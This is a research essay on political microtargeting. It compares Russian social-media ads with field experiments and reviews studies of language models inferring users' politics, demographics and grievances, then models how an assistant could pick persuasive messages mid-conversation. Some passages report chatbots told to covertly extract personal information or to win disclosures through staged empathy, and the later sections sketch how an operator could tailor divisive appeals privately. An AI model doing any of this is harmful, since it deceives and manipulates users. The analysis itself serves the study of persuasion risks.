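If chance decides who sees an advertisement, the people who see it and the people who don't should otherwise be alike, including in how likely they already were to vote. Critics of early experiments of this kind complained that they showed people too little advertising to matter, and one pollster compared them to testing the effect of a single potato chip on someone's health.

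Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed that complaint in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by studying a very large amount of advertising. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social-media advertising against Trump and for Joe Biden in five contested states. It targeted moderate voters who paid little attention to politics, but did not show the advertisements to a randomly chosen control group. The others were shown the advertisements an average of 754 times each.

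Official records for almost 2 million voters showed an average effect on turnout of −0.06 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The campaign raised turnout by about 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was narrowly statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the Russian advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election.

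The difference in exposure supports them. The Russian advertisements received about 40 million views from some 11.4 million Americans. That is three or four views per person over two years, compared with Acronym's average of 754 in eight months. Some people will have seen the Russian advertisements many more times, but few can have come near Acronym's average.

Smaller experiments had similar results. For *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter worked with a Democratic-leaning political committee that advertised on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen postal areas of Florida in 2018. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and the effect on the Democratic share of the vote was very small. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reviews earlier studies of turnout, some of which found small positive effects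 or effects that appeared only under certain conditions, but more often found none.

None of these campaigns did quite what the Russian agency did. Acronym's advertisements criticised a candidate, whereas the agency posed as the voice of the recipient's own community and told its members that voting was pointless. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the effects of conventional advertising, but weaker evidence about advertising under a false identity.

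### A small effect, or one too concentrated to see

There is good evidence that the agency was skilled at selecting its audience, but little that it changed their opinions. The advertisements may simply have persuaded few people. Most recipients saw few of them, in the middle of an election full of other messages, and the formulas favoured people who already agreed, who were more likely to click but less likely to change their minds.

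The other explanation is that the effect was real but confined to groups too small for these studies to examine. Suppose a set of advertisements kept one in ten members of a group from voting, and the group made up one-fiftieth of a sample. Average turnout would fall by 0.2 percentage points, well within most of these studies' margins of error. Reliably detecting even a one-point change takes nearly 40,000 people on each side of a comparison, but the study by Kim and colleagues had only 10,441 people in total. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers who report only averages will keep missing such effects.

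Acronym's campaign gives some support to both explanations. Its effects on the two sides nearly cancelled out, so an average close to zero did hide real differences between groups. But the effect on each side was under half a point, even after hundreds of views per person, so a much smaller Russian campaign is unlikely to have moved the electorate as a whole. The result doesn't show what happened among the Black voters whom the agency singled out and told not to vote. Bail and colleagues note that the most valid test would be to send messages like the agency's to randomly chosen users, but that this would be highly unethical.

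## How an AI system infers grievances from conversation

The Russian agency selected people who liked Malcolm X or the National Rifle Association and counted on enough of them sharing a complaint, without needing to know what any particular American felt. An AI assistant can work from the user's own sentences. Recent studies show that language models can often infer which party people support from a large amount of their writing, but can infer much less from a single ordinary conversation. Researchers have tested these abilities mostly on attributes such as age and party, and hardly at all on grievances.

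A man might ask an assistant to help him write to his council about a bus route that ended when the local mine closed. His request makes it nearly certain that he lives in a mining town, which is an attribute. It does not establish that he has a grievance, such as a belief that somebody betrayed the town. To infer that grievance, a system would have to conclude that he sees the closure as a wrong rather than bad luck. It would also need to know whom he blames, because a message attacking the government may mean little to someone who blames the mine's owner.

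### What people say outright

Current assistants easily recognise opinions that a user states. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested systems from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 7,500 scripted conversations. In most of them, an invented user discussed a topic such as abortion for seven messages and gave an opinion on it. On political topics, the user later asked the assistant to place them on a scale, usually from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). On the three topics with five grades of opinion, all six systems placed the users in line with the views they had expressed. Each step from one grade to the next moved the answer by between 0.5 and 2.5 points. Steps of 2.5 points would spread five grades across the whole scale, so some of these estimates were much coarser than others.

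The scripted users were unusually forthcoming. The assistants also had to infer a person's general politics from an opinion on one issue, which works for consistent partisans but could misclassify a socialist who opposes abortion.

Real users reveal a lot about themselves, but seldom their politics. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. The median user disclosed some within the first 14 per cent of their messages.

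About a quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education, and 11.6 per cent concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. Only 1.5 per cent contained political views, which is roughly one in 200 of all messages. A grievance could appear under any of these headings. For example, a complaint about a foreign-owned employer may count as information about work. The shares also varied by country, so they may not hold for Americans or Europeans. Mental state accounted for 16.9 per cent of the Brazilians' disclosures and 5 to 10 per cent elsewhere.

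### What wording and choice of subject reveal

People can also give away their politics without stating them. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to guess from people's online posts whether they were Republicans or Democrats. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers scored the guesses with the F1 measure, which combines how often a guess of a given party is right with how many of that party's supporters are correctly identified. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 in this test.

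The model scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit when it classified one text at a time. When the researchers combined only the guesses for each person in which the model had reported the most confidence, the score rose to 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, even from texts on non-political subjects. Posts about religion and health revealed more than posts about sport or music, and the model reported more confidence when a text contained words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have political associations.

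The conditions made the model's task easier. The Reddit users were active partisans, split almost evenly between the two parties, with no independents among them. They were also writing for an audience, often to win an argument, whereas people mostly write to an assistant to get something done.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that a model could infer much less from real conversations between people and assistants. They gave Kimi K2.6 single conversations from a collection of about 8,000 and asked it to infer seven facts about each user. It beat a rule that always gives the most common answer on only two of them, gender and proficiency in English. It got gender right 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rule. For education, its accuracy was 33 per cent and the rule's was 60 per cent.

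Politics was not among the seven facts, and the researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning to save money. Kimi also refused to answer for roughly 530 conversations, most of them on controversial subjects, where grievances are perhaps most likely to appear. Still, the result is consistent with the modest scores that Lee and colleagues got from single texts. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the amount of text.

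Zaman and Garimella had much more text for each person. They removed the messages in which users described themselves, then used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to guess three attributes from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. Place names may also have revealed users' countries, since the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them. In a smaller group of 212 Indians, the model scored 0.52 when guessing how each person had voted in the 2024 general election.

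Inferring personality appears to be harder still. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compares models' guesses with people's own answers to a short personality questionnaire. The best model's guesses had a correlation of about zero with the answers for "is outgoing". The best correlation for "tends to find fault with others", perhaps the item closest to a readiness to feel wronged, was 0.17. The study suggests such traits are hard to detect because people rarely use judgmental language unprompted.

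These results are more modest than those in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which first drew attention to the subject. In that study, GPT-4 was asked to infer eight attributes, including place, income and sex, from the comments of 520 Reddit users, and it was right 85.5 per cent of the time. In one illustration, someone complained of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and the model named Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. After a commercial tool removed explicit mentions of places, the model still identified location correctly 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

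However, the researchers did not know the true answers. They inferred them by reading the profiles, and tested the model only on attributes of which they were at least "quite certain". The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on attributes those readers could infer with confidence. It does not show how often an ordinary person's writing reveals enough to infer such attributes.

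### What the model represents about the user

A system can use a fact about someone without stating it. Researchers look for such facts by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the user from a model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat, an earlier Meta model, to recognise each user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users for this purpose. On conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

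That accuracy is weaker evidence of an internal user model than it looks. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations, without access to the model's internal activity, and it was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The invented users were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting revealing words. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes.

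A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more persuasive because they changed the chatbot's internal activity and observed the effect on its answers. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers pushed its activity towards "low socioeconomic status", it said there were no direct flights. Across 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the push from the answers in at least 93 per cent of cases. The model therefore has internal features that can make it treat users differently, but this experiment does not show whether it sets those features correctly for real people.

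The researchers tested the system by having 19 people chat with it while a dashboard displayed its guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, and all or nearly all were in the 18 to 64 age group. Guessing "college-educated adult woman" every time would have scored about 86 per cent. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, the best probe scored about 70 out of 100 at telling two equally common groups apart, where random guessing would score 50.

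An assistant may treat users differently without inferring anything about who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salary and other practical matters at the end of real conversations. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversations, while the statistically significant differences between demographic groups averaged only $342. The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did, although some subjects were more common in certain groups. An assistant could similarly respond to talk of a mine closure in a way that suits aggrieved residents without representing anything about the person who raised it, which would be closer to contextual targeting than to profiling.

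### What memory adds

A single conversation often reveals little, so memory matters mainly because it lets an assistant accumulate evidence. Lee and colleagues got better results by combining texts, and an assistant could similarly learn from a year of chats about recipes, schools and car repairs, even if no single chat was conclusive.

Some stored entries come close to describing a grievance. One of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined recorded that the user had a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". That entry describes a feeling and its subject. An entry recording resentment about a mine closure would describe both, and also someone to blame.

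A system can also use a person's chat history to write a fuller description of them. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a model wrote up to 20 lines about a person from that person's own ChatGPT messages, with instructions to consider recurring concerns, tone and even what the person left out. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that profiled each user's demographics, interests and personality from at most 30 minutes of use. They were studying how people react to advertisements in a chatbot's answers, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the profiles were accurate. Neither method restricts the model to a fixed set of labels, so either could describe a grievance, whether or not the person actually holds it.

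ChatGPT may extend a few opinions stored in its memory to other subjects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied, and some recommended going to church. The test predates the 2026 upgrade to ChatGPT's memory.

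Memory can also preserve mistakes. If an assistant wrongly concludes in March that a user resents immigrants and stores that conclusion, the error becomes part of the evidence for its reply in October. The user might correct the error, but only after finding it.

### What a follow-up question can draw out

A system that has only a weak hint about a user can ask questions to learn more. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023 by instructing one copy of GPT-4 to hold a pleasant conversation while secretly working out the other party's location, age and sex. Other copies played the users and were told not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the first copy guessed right 59 per cent of the time.

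Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their instructions and underlying model. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, while others were instructed to seek personal information, either by asking openly, by being useful first, or by responding with empathy and relatable stories. The chatbots that sought personal information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The empathetic approach worked best overall, and participants thought it hardly riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

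Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot's instructions affect how much people disclose. The researchers counted personal information, but the result probably matters even more for grievances. People can state their age when asked directly, but a story of having been wronged usually comes out in response to sympathy. If an assistant asks the man with the bus route how the closure has affected his family, it might learn within one message whom he blames. It could ask the same question just to write a better letter, so the question alone doesn't show whether anyone is looking for a grievance.

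### Stand-ins for a grievance

All of these studies measure something that may accompany a grievance, rather than the grievance itself. For *Talk2AI* (2026), Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues recorded 3,080 conversations between 770 Italians and AI models about climate change, anxiety over mathematics and health misinformation. They also asked participants whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past year and where they stood on an imagined social ladder. Researchers could use these data to test whether a model can detect financial trouble, but that wouldn't show whether it can infer a grievance, because somebody who can't pay a bill may blame an employer, the government or nobody.

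| Study | What the researchers measured | What it would leave open about a resident of the mining town |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Republican or Democrat | Supporters of either party may feel betrayed |
| Timoneda | Position on a political scale | Whether the closure matters to the person at all |
| Zaman and Garimella | Kinds of disclosure; demographics; vote | Whether a message about work or mood blames anyone |
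| Chen and colleagues | Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | How the person explains their circumstances |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Unpaid bills, perceived social rank | Whether the person thinks the hardship unjust |
| Dash and colleagues | Feelings, beliefs and goals in stored memories | How many of these entries are grievances |

The last row comes closest, but it covers what ChatGPT stored, not whether the entries are true. A proper test would compare a model's conclusions from people's chats with their own answers about whether they feel wronged and by whom. Party preference is a poor substitute because people in different parties can hold the same grievance, and most members of a party don't share any particular one.

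### Stereotypes, borrowed questions and invented characters

Wrong guesses about users tend to follow stereotypes. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, Llama 3.3 misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and its explanations cited their fluent English or technical skill. The same tendency would presumably distort guesses about grievances. For example, a model that associates mining towns with resentment would attribute resentment to miners who were glad to leave the pit, and overlook a dentist in a wealthy suburb who is furious that it closed.

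A chat may also contain the vocabulary of a grievance that the user does not hold. A daughter may ask how her father can appeal against losing his disability payments, and a journalist may ask why former miners feel abandoned. Zaman and Garimella found a simple version of this problem in their sample, where some first-person statements were lines from riddles.

Role-play makes a user's grievances harder to infer, because the user writes in the first person as a character. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play chatbots, used a language model to analyse descriptions of the chatbots, and asked it separately for the age of the chatbot's character and the age of the user within the scenario. Either age may differ from that of the person typing. Similarly, someone who spends an evening playing a betrayed soldier plotting revenge has shown the system a story they enjoy, but not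 necessarily a grievance of their own.

### A rare grievance among 100,000 users

Even an accurate system produces many false positives when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of an assistant's 100,000 users believe that somebody betrayed their town, and that the system recognises 90 per cent of them but wrongly attributes the belief to 10 per cent of everyone else. It would identify 900 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly. No study has shown that a model can infer grievances this accurately.

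people correctly identified = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

people wrongly identified = 99,000 × 0.10 = 9,900

share of identifications that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,900) ≈ 8.3 per cent

Eleven out of twelve people whom the system picks out do not hold the grievance, mostly because people without it far outnumber those with it. The system wrongly picks out a tenth of the 99,000 people who do not hold the grievance, which is 9,900 people, and correctly picks out nine-tenths of the 1,000 who do, which is 900.

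A stricter system that acted only on strong evidence would do better. It might find 50 per cent of the aggrieved and misjudge 1 per cent of the rest, picking out 500 people correctly and 990 wrongly. About a third of its identifications would then be right, but it would miss half of the aggrieved. The confidence scores that Lee and colleagues collected could support such a rule, since the model's most confident guesses about party were also its most accurate.

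A follow-up question also helps. Suppose the first system asked all 10,800 people it had picked out about the mine, and again classed 90 per cent of the aggrieved and 10 per cent of the others as aggrieved. It would keep 810 of the aggrieved and 990 of the others, so 45 per cent of the remaining identifications would be right. This assumes that errors in the second judgment are independent of errors in the first. The daughter who asked on her father's behalf may well answer the follow-up on his behalf too, which would confirm the mistake.

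How much these errors matter depends on the use. An advertiser would be pleased with the first result, because the 10,800 people are about eight times as likely as the average user to hold the grievance, and wasted advertisements cost little. An assistant that built the grievance into its replies to the same people would be addressing a belief that 9,900 of them do not hold.

### Compared with Facebook's interest labels

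An assistant can obtain much more detail about a person than the Russian agency got from Facebook's labels. An advertiser who chose the label "African-American history" learned nothing about what a particular person thought of the police or the election. A user who complains to an assistant can reveal how they feel they were wronged, who they blame and the words they use for both. But if the user has only asked for a few recipes and a cover letter, the assistant may know less about them than Facebook did from a list of liked pages.

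Nobody has tested both methods on the same people, so their accuracy can't be compared directly. The closest evidence comes from the 212 Indians, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories to Zaman and Garimella. Guesses about their vote scored 0.52 when based on ChatGPT logs, 0.46 when based on Google searches, and 0.29 when based on the videos they had watched. Searches were more revealing about religion and income. Overall, chat logs were comparable to older records of behaviour, though the sample is small. Facebook's labels also didn't need to be as accurate, because a label that was wrong about individuals, like the one for *The Breakfast Club*, could still pick out the right group.

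Facebook's labels probably covered a larger share of the population for the agency's purposes, because people could acquire them without writing about politics. Timoneda cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google's assistants. But only about one message in 200 contains political views, so an assistant can guess the party of many more users than will tell it about a grievance.

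## How selection changes when it happens during the conversation

An advertiser on Facebook, like the Russian agency, looks for people who will welcome a message it already has, while an assistant has to choose what to write to the person who has opened a chat. For example, if an operator wants an assistant to win support for a candidate and someone asks about a bus route, the assistant picks the points about the candidate that seem most likely to persuade that person.

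Both procedures match messages with people, so the same arithmetic shows what the matching is worth and how accurate it has to be.

### What selection adds

gain from selection = average effect when each person gets the best message for them, given what is known − effect of the best single message sent to everyone

The benefit of tailoring a choice to each person depends on what is known about them. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) makes this point about treatments. An ideal rule gives each person whichever treatment works better for them, so its average result is never worse than that of the best single treatment. A real rule can use only the recorded facts about each person, so it usually gains less.

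The choice of baseline matters too, because any campaign can send its strongest message to everyone. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports an experiment during the 2020 presidential election that compared people who saw a random anti-Biden advertisement with people who saw the one a statistical model predicted would work best on them. Part of any difference between the groups comes from showing the stronger advertisements more often, which a campaign could do with a focus group and no personal data. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98 per cent of the effect on unaligned voters to the matching itself, but the experiment deliberately used five advertisements, none of which was likely to outperform the others.

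Matching also adds nothing unless the best message for some people differs from the best message for others. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, call this a crossover and illustrate it with a company that texts its customers either that a sale ends today or that few items remain. In one hypothetical test, the average customer spends 24.5 after the first text and 26.5 after the second, but richer customers respond better to the first, so matching the text to income raises the average to 26.9. In another test, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Responses still vary with income, but the second text works better on practically everyone, so the company should send everyone the second text.

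In two large trials of messages encouraging flu vaccination, Shchetkina and Berman found that matching messages to people improved on the best single message by 4 per cent and 18 per cent. They calculate that the most promising way to increase these gains would be to use messages that each appeal to different people, as divisive messages do by definition.

### An invented example

Suppose a candidate wants support in a town whose mine has closed. Group A, 30 per cent of residents, believes the government betrayed the town. In message 1, the candidate agrees with them and attacks the government. In message 2, the candidate promises to restore a bus route. The town and all the numbers are invented, and the effects are measured in points on a 100-point scale of support.

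| | Group A (30%) | Everyone else (70%) | Average if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1, betrayal | +6 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Message 2, bus route | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |

Without selection, the candidate can do no better than send everyone the bus message, for an average of 1.0. With perfect selection, Group A gets the betrayal message and everyone else gets the bus message:

0.30 × 6 + 0.70 × 1 = 2.5

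The gain from perfect selection is therefore 1.5 points. If the campaign identifies people correctly 80 per cent of the time in each group, some of Group A get the weaker message and some of the others get one that repels them:

0.30 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.70 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −2) = 1.50 + 0.28 = 1.78

Being wrong about one person in five therefore removes nearly half the gain. At an accuracy of about 58 per cent the average falls to 1.0, and below that the candidate would do better to send everyone the bus message. A campaign that knew its guesses were so poor would ignore them. Campaigns lose this way when they overrate their data. Nobody has measured how accurately a model can infer a belief like Group A's from conversation.

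The gain depends heavily on how the betrayal message affects people outside Group A. In the next table only that number changes.

| Effect of the betrayal message on everyone else | Best single message to all | Perfect selection | Gain | Accuracy needed to beat the best single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Selection can't beat it |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 68% |
| −2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 58% |
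| −10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 84% |

If outsiders don't mind the betrayal message, the candidate can broadcast it and doesn't need selection. Selection helps most with messages that repel outsiders, because the candidate couldn't use them otherwise. Once a message is too unpopular to broadcast, making it more offensive doesn't increase the benefit of selection, but it does make each mistake in selection more damaging.

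*Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) uses similar reasoning to explain why politicians who only want votes take extreme positions. Moving away from the centre helps a politician if it brings out more of their own supporters than of the opponent's, which can happen when their own supporters are more likely to hear about it. In the model, extremism increases with the ability to target messages.

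Hersh and Schaffner's *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011) reports a 2010 survey experiment with numbers much like the invented ones. It described a fictional candidate for Congress who promised to work hard for the middle class, religious conservatives, unions or Latinos. When a Republican candidate named religious conservatives instead of the middle class, support rose by about 23 points among born-again Christians, who were 32 per cent of the sample, and fell by about 30 among everyone else. Making the religious promise to everyone would therefore lower support by about 13 points on average, while making it only to born-again Christians would raise it by about 7. To gain anything, the campaign would have to classify voters correctly about 74 per cent of the time.

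But this was the only clear gain among the six combinations of party and narrow group they tested. In the version published two years later, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), they conclude that voters who receive a promise meant for someone else penalise the candidate enough to erase the benefits of targeting.

A mismatch may do less harm when the message is gentler. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed some people charity appeals written for their opposites, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might read one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. They found that mismatched appeals were less effective in one experiment and that matched appeals were more effective in the other.

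Selection also adds less when the general message is strong. If the bus message moved everyone by 4 points, perfect selection would yield 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 from giving everyone the bus message. An assistant may well have such a message available, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, of the instructions tested, telling models to supply new information made them most persuasive.

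### Updating the guess after each remark

An advertiser has to settle for whatever a person's recorded attributes suggest when the advertisement goes out. An assistant can revise its estimate with every message the user writes. If p is the probability that a user belongs to Group A, the expected effect of the betrayal message is:

6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2

This exceeds the bus message's 1 point once p is above 0.375. Knowing nothing about a resident, the assistant would start at 0.30 and mention the bus route. Then the user writes, "They'd never have shut it if we lived near the capital." Suppose that people in Group A are four times as likely as others to write this. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by four:

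starting odds = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

after one remark: 0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71, a probability of about 0.63

after a second, independent remark: 1.71 × 4 ≈ 6.86, a probability of about 0.87

One remark raises the expected effect of the betrayal message from 0.4 points to about 3.1, which is enough to change the choice of message. A second remark raises it to about 5.0. This is the earlier calculation in another form, because each remark is as strong as the evidence from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time in each group (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4).

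Remarks can also point away from Group A. If the second remark were "It had been losing money for years", and people outside Group A were four times as likely to write it, the estimate would drop back to 0.30 and the bus message would again be better. Allowing for such reversals, and assuming each remark points to the right group 80 per cent of the time, the average effect across all users is 1.78 points after one remark, 1.88 after two and 2.13 after three. Most of the gain comes from the first informative remark.

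The arithmetic holds only for new evidence. Somebody who adds that the government has always looked after the capital has mostly repeated the first complaint. Language models also only approximate Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes tests in which models decided whether to convict a defendant. The models deviated from the rule in predictable ways even when instructed to follow it, and they convicted more often when the evidence formed a coherent story. An assistant with the same tendency might give too much weight to remarks that fit a familiar story.

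Microsoft researchers have built a commercial system that selects in this way. In *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for beach holidays at Christmas with direct flights from Heathrow, then adds, "Anything not in the Caribbean." The system combines this with the earlier request before it searches for advertisements. A separate component first decides whether to show an advertisement. In training, it earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing a suitable moment and loses 2 for showing an advertisement at an unsuitable one. With those scores, showing an advertisement is the better choice only when the moment is more than 60 per cent likely to be suitable. The system looks for things people want to buy, and its designers intend it to avoid showing advertisements in sensitive conversations. A political operator could use the same structure with a lower penalty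 for showing a message at an unsuitable moment.

### Other differences between the two procedures

When an assistant selects who receives a message, there is no audience list. This helps the targeter, because nobody has to work out beforehand which interests go with a grievance, and outsiders have no list to inspect. But it also makes a campaign harder to plan, because an operator cannot know in advance how many users will suit the betrayal message, while an advertiser can plan with the audience estimates that Ribeiro and colleagues used.

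Separate conversations also let a campaign make different cases to people who want opposite things. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) models a challenger who needs votes from both left and right to beat a status quo in the middle. Policies run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the challenger may be vague but may not lie. One public message cannot win over both sides, because any belief about the policy that attracts one side puts off the other. In private, the challenger can tell left-wing voters that the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. In this example, each range is just attractive enough, and the challenger wins whenever the true policy falls within both, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears if every voter can see every message, so an assistant's users would have to compare their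 chats to protect themselves.

An assistant can revise its message after each reply, which should favour the targeter. David Rand, a management professor at MIT, explains in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that a company selling goods learns whether people bought them, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about attitudes or votes. A chat reply gives faster feedback than either, but people may be polite, or stop answering without changing their minds. An ordinary assistant also lacks the belief ratings that *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collected from people. The paper collected them during the conversation because a measurement at the end can hide whether beliefs changed steadily or in a few fragile moments.

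An assistant could try to infer whether its messages are persuading the user. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reports that small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could identify where in a dialogue persuasion succeeded or failed. The signs clustered around the middle turns in conversations between people, but in the last one or two turns in model-generated dialogues. An operator that tuned an assistant on simulated users could therefore learn the wrong timing. Revising messages during the conversation also has no proven advantage, since *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from interaction over a single generic message.

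An assistant's operator pays very little for each additional message. The Russian advertisements were also cheap, at roughly a quarter of a cent per view, but somebody had to write each version. A model can write a version for one person, or for a group too small to be worth a copywriter's time, which helps the targeter most when few people share the grievance.

However, an assistant can reach only people who start a conversation, which gives the advertiser an advantage. Perfect selection in the invented town is worth 2.5 points per person, so an assistant would have to reach 40 per cent as many residents as a broadcast of the bus message to have the same total effect. The people who start a chat are not a random sample, which partly offsets this disadvantage. If more than 37.5 per cent of those who ask about the lost bus route belong to Group A, the betrayal message is the better choice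 even before anyone mentions blame.

Finally, the user can argue back or ask for the other side. The betrayal advertisement presents only the candidate's case, but a user talking to an assistant can ask why the mine closed and may learn that it was losing money. Such answers work against the targeter, unless the operator has told the assistant to avoid them. But an objection also helps the operator, because it lowers the estimated probability that the user belongs to Group A and shows what the next message has to address.

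In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models were less persuasive in conversations where the models argued, and somewhat more persuasive where they asked personal questions. A model may argue more when the user is already resisting, so arguing may not be what made it less persuasive. Users also have to notice an attempt to persuade them before they can resist it, and noticing may not be enough. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, put pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities, and the matched advertisements kept their persuasive advantage.

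## Whether matching the message to the person persuades more

The mining-town candidate's gain from selection came from invented numbers. Researchers can measure the real effects by giving some people a message matched to them and others a message that ignores who they are. They have found that choosing among finished advertisements by a single attribute can be clearly more persuasive than showing everyone the best one. But AI models that tailor their own arguments to personal data have seldom persuaded people more than the same models without the data.

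Nearly all of these researchers tried to move people towards a position those people did not hold. The Russian advertisements mostly went to people who already agreed with their message, so the researchers' results may not apply to those advertisements.

### Choosing among finished advertisements

The experiment closest to an ordinary Facebook campaign is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, David Rand and three colleagues. According to MIT News, the researchers first tested video advertisements for two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. Each person watched one advertisement or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used the responses to build a statistical model of which advertisement worked best on which kind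 of person. In a second round, more than 5,000 people each received either the basic information, the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or one chosen for them using the model.

Choosing each person's advertisement by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Choosing by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further gain. A 70 per cent gain means that if the single best advertisement raised support by 2 points, the matched one would raise it by 3.4. The gain varied a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

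This study tested only the selection of advertisements, not rewriting them for each person. It is also the best evidence that the Russian agency's rudimentary targeting could have made its advertisements more persuasive. An advertiser learns roughly as much from someone's interest in Malcolm X or the Republican Party as from a single attribute, and matching on a single attribute was enough to increase persuasion in this study.

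Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment with five anti-Biden advertisements, which also tested choosing among fixed messages, supports the same conclusion. Another draft of that study, Harukawa's *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, reports the gain for unaligned voters who had not yet voted. These are people a campaign might still win over, unlike the committed partisans who tend to welcome divisive messages.

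### Matching to personality

Language models made it easy to write a different text for each kind of person. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for advertisements aimed at, for example, "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", then checked whether extraverts liked them better than introverts did. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total and tested 33 such matches. Thirty were in the expected direction, and 20 of those were statistically significant.

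In one of the political tests, participants read five speeches in favour of climate action, each built on a different moral value, and said how much of a possible $100 they would give to the politician. More liberal participants favoured the speeches about fairness and care over those about loyalty, authority and purity, but a difference of one standard deviation in liberalism was associated with a difference of only about $2. In a later test, where each participant read just one speech, matching still raised people's ratings of the speech but had no significant effect on how much they would donate.

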